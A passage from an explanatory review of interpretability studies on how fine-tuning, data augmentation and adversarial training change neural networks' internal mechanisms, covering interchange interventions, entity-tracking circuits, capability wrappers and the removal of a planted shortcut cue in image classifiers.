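Geiger and colleagues then apply one update of interchange intervention training, which adjusts the weights so that the network gives the predicted output after a swap. The 0.45 becomes 0.5012, the 0.5 becomes 0.5512, and the 1 that the network subtracts becomes 0.9488. The output weights on the two hidden values also become slightly larger than 1. The swap that gave −0.05 now gives about 0.13, and all 32 swaps pass. The network's outputs for the four ordinary inputs do not change.

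No test of the network's answers could have detected this change. It is debatable whether the network also changed its strategy, since both versions add two weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold. The first version failed only on combinations of hidden values that no real input produces, and it failed on those because its margins were small. A score below 100% can therefore come from small numerical differences as well as from a different procedure.

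### Augmentation compared with training on internal states

Geiger and colleagues tested interchange intervention training on three larger tasks and compared it with ordinary data augmentation on two of them. In the first, the input is a grid of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit determines which of the other three the network must name: 0 to 3 means top right, 4 to 6 means bottom left, and 7 to 9 means bottom right. Some digits never appear in certain positions during training, and the test uses these missing combinations.

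For augmentation, the researchers swapped quarters of the images at random and worked out the new answers. For interchange intervention training, they swapped the corresponding internal states. They also trained the network so that a probe could read each digit. The table shows accuracy (%).

| Training | Answers, training images | Answers, test images | Swaps, training images | Swaps, test images |
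|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1 | 0.0 | 88.8 | 20.6 |
| Readable by a probe | 99.6 | 0.0 | 89.4 | 20.5 |
| Augmentation | 99.4 | 90.9 | 98.9 | 92.0 |
| Interchange interventions | 99.6 | 93.9 | 99.0 | 94.9 |
| Interchange interventions, same position only | 99.4 | 0.1 | 99.5 | 16.9 |

Augmentation improved the network's internal structure almost as much as training on that structure directly. Both methods show the network familiar digits in new positions. The last row suggests this is why they worked, since the network failed the test when the researchers swapped states only between matching positions.

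However, the measurement on this task is close to a test of behavior. The swaps are made near the start of the network, where the state for each quarter of the image still depends almost entirely on that quarter. Swapping two states there is therefore nearly the same as swapping two pieces of the image, and the augmented network was trained on images with swapped pieces.

The language task gave a very different result. The model must decide how two sentences are related, such as "every baker happily eats some stale bread" and "some angry baker does not eat some bread". A sound procedure first works out the relation between "happily eats some stale bread" and "eat some bread". The researchers created altered copies of the examples by moving such phrases from one to another, and fine-tuned BERT on them. BERT then answered perfectly, but its interchange intervention accuracy for the relation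 between the phrases was very low. Training on internal states gave close to 100% on both measures, provided the swaps took place in the sixth layer or later.

This is some of the most direct evidence that augmentation can produce correct answers without producing the expected internal steps. But the researchers tested for the relation only at the position of the verb in the first sentence, across several layers. The augmented model may compute it elsewhere or spread it over several positions. The comparison favors interchange intervention training, which forces the model to represent the relation at the tested location.

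The third task did not include a comparison with augmentation. In it, a network reads a command such as "walk to the small yellow cylinder" and must produce the right moves on a grid. The table shows how often its moves were exactly right, with and without swaps, on commands unlike those in training.

| What was new in the test | Answers, ordinary training | Answers, interchange interventions | Swaps, ordinary training | Swaps, interchange interventions |
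|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination with a colour | 56.0% | 74.1% | 44.3% | 70.6% |
| Combination with a size | 41.7% | 65.7% | 35.6% | 65.2% |
| Direction of the target | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 5.2% |
| Longer sequence of moves | 5.7% | 10.2% | 0.3% | 4.8% |

Better structure coincided with better answers on new colours and sizes, but the network still failed almost completely on new directions. The method also requires a developer to write down the correct procedure and decide where in the network each step belongs. This is feasible for generated puzzles but much harder for an insurer's letters.

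### Fine-tuning that strengthens a mechanism

Most research on how fine-tuning changes a model's mechanisms uses ordinary training data. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied entity tracking. The model reads a description of what is in seven boxes, such as "The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q", and completes "Box F contains the". Training on arithmetic happens to make models better at this task.

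The researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B and tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model. Guessing would give 14% accuracy.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy of the 72 heads alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Nothing | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with a small set of added weights | 82% | 73% |
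| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, with all weights trained | 82% | 72% |

Further patching showed that one group of heads finds the position of the right object in the text, another passes that position on, and a third uses it to fetch the object's name. The groups do the same jobs in all four models, so the researchers conclude that fine-tuning strengthens an existing mechanism.

The original heads account for less than half of the improvement, though, since they gained about 7 points and the whole model gained 16. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in the arithmetic-trained models from scratch, they found 175 heads instead of the original 72. The additional heads did the same kinds of work as the original ones.

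To find out which step had improved, the researchers copied activations from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B while both processed the same text. Copying the output of the heads that fetch the name raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. This is weak evidence that those heads had improved, because their output contains the answer. Copying the output of the heads that pass on the position is a better test, and it also raised accuracy substantially.

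Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, found similar strengthening when they fine-tuned the small model GPT-2 on the same task they were measuring. The model completes sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to". The gap between its scores for "Rebecca" and "Mark" rose from about 3.5 to 26.8 over 100 passes through the data, and the heads in the original circuit produced all but about 0.4 of the final gap. Even heads that lower the correct name's score became stronger.

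They also fine-tuned GPT-2 on deliberately wrong copies, in which the last name was a random one or the giver's own. The model learned to do the task badly without gaining a new mechanism. For example, the heads that copy the right name lost that ability when the training answers were random names. After a few passes through correct data, the original mechanism came back. Augmented data with wrong answers might damage a mechanism in a similar way, although a typical data set has far fewer errors.

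### Wrappers around an old capability

A fine-tuned model can also keep its old capability and add a small correction to the output. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, call this correction a wrapper. They trained small transformers to count letters in a string, almost always the letter a, and then fine-tuned them to count the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more b than a, so a model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding 1.

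Several tests suggest that the models did something like this:

- The models did well on new strings only if these also contained one more b than a.
- A probe could still read the number of a's from the activations.
- Removing just 5 to 15 neurons, the individual units of the network, brought back the ability to count a's and made the models worse at the new task.

Each of these tests has weaknesses, but together they are good evidence that the models had added a shortcut to a skill they already had.

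The experiment also varied how often the shortcut worked during fine-tuning, which makes it relevant to augmentation. A model with enough earlier practice at counting b's learned to count them properly as long as the shortcut failed in some of the examples. A model with very little earlier practice also needed a higher learning rate, meaning larger changes to the weights at each step. Altered data may therefore be more effective at getting a model to use a skill it already has than at teaching it a new one.

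Jain and colleagues found that old capabilities also survive fine-tuning in models that write simple English stories. They trained models to write stories with plot twists and then fine-tuned them to stop. After one version of this fine-tuning, 12% of the stories had a twist, the same as for a control model that had never learned to write them. They then trained both models to write twists, and after 30 steps, 56% of the fine-tuned model's stories had one, compared with 31% of the control's.

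### Changes in connections

Strengthening may be more common when a model is already fairly good at a task. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, chose arithmetic tasks that their models initially did poorly on. For example, fine-tuning all the weights raised accuracy on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300 from 18.3% to 79.2%. The researchers looked for circuits at regular intervals during fine-tuning and found that the components stayed mostly the same, while the connections between them changed two to three times as much.

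Part of that difference comes from the method. The study defines a circuit as the 5% of connections with the highest scores. A small change in score can move a connection into or out of the circuit, whereas a component stays in as long as it keeps one connection. So connections would probably change more than components even if the scores varied at random.

A further experiment suggests that the changes are not just noise. The researchers added trainable weights to the five layers whose connections had changed most. Accuracy on the same addition and subtraction task was 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they chose five layers at random.

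These results are compatible with those of Prakash and colleagues, because a model can change its strategy while keeping its components. In the pear problem with Liz's plums, a model could keep using the same heads and MLPs to add numbers but stop passing them the 4. It would then leave out the plums, but a list of its components would be unchanged. Finding the same components after training is therefore weak evidence that the strategy is the same.

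*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) reports that new attention heads appear when models learn to write long reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions added many heads to the circuit, and most of them stayed. Reinforcement learning with GRPO added only a few, which appeared and disappeared as the reward fluctuated.

It is less clear whether the new heads do the reasoning. The researchers found the circuits by comparing the openings of answers, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" from a reasoning model and "To determine the molecular" from an ordinary one. This comparison may identify heads that control writing style. The table shows the effect of switching off different groups of heads in two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

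| Heads switched off | 1.5B model, AIME 2024 | 1.5B model, AIME 2025 | 7B model, AIME 2024 | 7B model, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 26.6% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| New "reasoning" heads | 26.6% | 16.6% | 53.3% | 46.6% |
| Heads for trivia questions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

In the larger model, switching off the reasoning heads raised the scores. With 30 problems per test, the 13-point rise is only four problems, but it still counts against the idea that these heads are essential. In another model, switching off about ten of the heads that fine-tuning added brought most scores close to zero. Switching off the trivia heads had the same effect on the 1.5B model, so a collapse in scores doesn't show that a head is specific to reasoning.

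*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) also argues for a broad change. It tracks the internal states of models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters over a whole chain of thought and finds that reasoning models move between more clearly separated stages than their base models do. However, a model could also show this pattern by using familiar steps in a more regular order.

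### A planted cue that clean data did not remove

A developer who knows that a model relies on a shortcut might fine-tune it on data without the shortcut. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) show in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* why this can fail. They took photos from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten categories, and added a small box whose position gave away the category. They trained networks on a mixture of photos with and without the box, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 clean photos.

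The table shows accuracy (%) for networks whose original training data had the box in 80% of photos. In the last column, the researchers kept the box and replaced the photo with one from another category, so a high score means the network classifies by the box. A network that doesn't use the box would score about 10%.

| Fine-tuning method | No box | Box in its usual place | Box in a random place | Box kept, photo replaced |
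|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, small learning rate | 69.9 | 98.4 | 15.7 | 90.9 |
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 71.3 | 97.7 | 37.6 | 63.6 |
| Last layer only | 65.1 | 81.8 | 27.0 | 53.2 |
| Connectivity-based | 70.0 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 9.7 |

The ordinary methods look as good as the connectivity-based one on clean photos, but the networks they produced still followed the box whenever it was present. Clean photos contain no box, so a tendency to follow it doesn't lower a network's score on them. A network can therefore get better at recognising objects without changing how it responds to the box.

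The researchers explain the same result in terms of the network's weights. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights before and after fine-tuning, the points on the straight line between them are:

θ(*t*) = (1 − *t*)θ₁ + *t*θ₂, for *t* from 0 to 1

Each point is a network whose loss the researchers can measure. If the loss never rises above a straight line between its values at the two ends, the networks are linearly connected. After ordinary fine-tuning with a small or medium learning rate, the two networks were usually linearly connected and responded to the box in similar ways. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that networks that are not linearly connected must rely on different features, apart from trivial differences such as the order of the neurons. They prove a version of this for a simple network and support it with experiments on larger ones.

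Ordinary fine-tuning did remove the cue when the learning rate was large, but a large learning rate can also destroy useful features. It also removed the cue when the box had revealed the category in every original photo, because the network had learned nothing about the objects themselves and had to learn a new way to classify clean photos.

Connectivity-based fine-tuning, the method that removed the cue, has three aims:

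- It trains the network to classify the clean photos correctly.
- It raises the loss at points on the line back to the original weights, which pushes the network away from its old solution.
- For each category, it brings the average internal state for photos with the box close to the average for photos without it.

The removal was sometimes incomplete. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the resulting network still scored 27.9% when the researchers kept the box and replaced the photo, compared with 90.5% after ordinary fine-tuning at a medium learning rate.

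The comparison leaves out the most obvious form of augmentation, training on photos with the box in random places. That would penalise the network for following the box, as in the theory of randomised cues, and might have worked just as well. The experiment shows that training on data without the shortcut may not remove it, but it does not show that data in which the shortcut fails would also be inadequate. Similarly, adding more ordinary word problems may do little to change how a language model handles distractors.

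### Neurons after adversarial training

Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, examined individual neurons in BERT. They compared ordinary training with two methods, PGD-AT and LDS, that make small adversarial changes to the vectors representing words instead of to the words themselves. They then fine-tuned models to label parts of speech and found the neurons most closely associated with each label. For each group, they checked how many of the words that activated it most strongly had the group's label.

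Summed over the eight labels the researchers report, 33 of 71 words matched after ordinary training, 40 of 76 after LDS and 48 of 73 after PGD-AT. They conclude that adversarial training produces more specialised neurons, and suggest that this explains why models trained this way do better on new text.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. The counts are small, and the pattern reverses for past-tense verbs, where the matches fell from five out of five to none. Label predictions based on only the ten highest-ranked neurons were 34.2% accurate after ordinary training, 38.6% after LDS and 35.3% after PGD-AT. PGD-AT produced the most specialised neurons but improved accuracy by only about one percentage point over ordinary training. Like a probe, the word test shows an association without showing that the model uses those neurons.

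These results provide little evidence about training on altered text. In a separate test on film reviews, the models trained on altered vectors were not much more robust than ordinary BERT, and on one set of reviews attacks succeeded against them more often than against BERT. The most robust model there was trained on reviews translated into another language and back, which lowered the success rate of attacks from 63.8% to 41.6%. Altinisik and colleagues did not examine that model's neurons.

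### Few comparisons on altered reasoning problems

There seem to be few, if any, published studies that compare a language model's circuits or features before and after training on altered reasoning problems with correct answers. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 come close:

- *Fragile Reasoning* fine-tuned chosen layers to repair failures on altered maths problems. It reports how many answers improved, but not whether the patching results changed.
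- *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail* (2026) uses probes to compare how models process ordinary and adversarial questions, but its main experiments use models without further fine-tuning.
- Chhabra and colleagues compared circuits before and after training on altered sentences, but the altered sentences had wrong answers.
- *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) followed the internal features of small models while they learned tic-tac-toe by reinforcement learning. The models played much better, but mainly because they made better use of surface features of the prompt, not because they developed strategic reasoning. The study did not test the effect of altered training problems.

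The missing experiment could test the three explanations for a higher score. Researchers would look for the activation that represents Omar's count and measure how much Liz's 4 plums affect the total. They would then train one copy of the model on problems with distractors and another on ordinary problems for the same length of time, and repeat the measurements on both. If training replaced the doubling rule, the activation for Omar's count should appear only after training. If training made an existing mechanism more reliable, the activation should be present from the start and affect the answer more consistently after training. If the model learned a shortcut based on units, the 4 should lose its influence when it refers to plums but keep it when it refers to pears. Measuring only how far the activations moved, as in the study of models trained to recover from corrupted solutions, would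 not distinguish these explanations.

Such an experiment would still depend on the researchers' choice of cut-off and task. Prakash and colleagues' method for ranking heads does not determine how many belong in the circuit. They started with 90 and removed those that contributed less than 1%, which left 72. Wang and colleagues kept 5% of connections, whereas earlier work on simpler tasks had kept 1% to 2%. A different cut-off could make the circuits before and after training look more or less alike. The task matters too, because the circuit a model uses to name the contents of a box may show little about how it handles a word problem.

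Most of the circuit studies also use small or old models and tasks with very short answers. A current reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers, and can store intermediate results in that text as well as in its activations. A circuit for one word of the output covers only a small part of that process. Fine-tuning may mostly strengthen existing mechanisms in current reasoning models too, but the experiments on entity tracking and letter counting are too unlike the way those models work to establish it.
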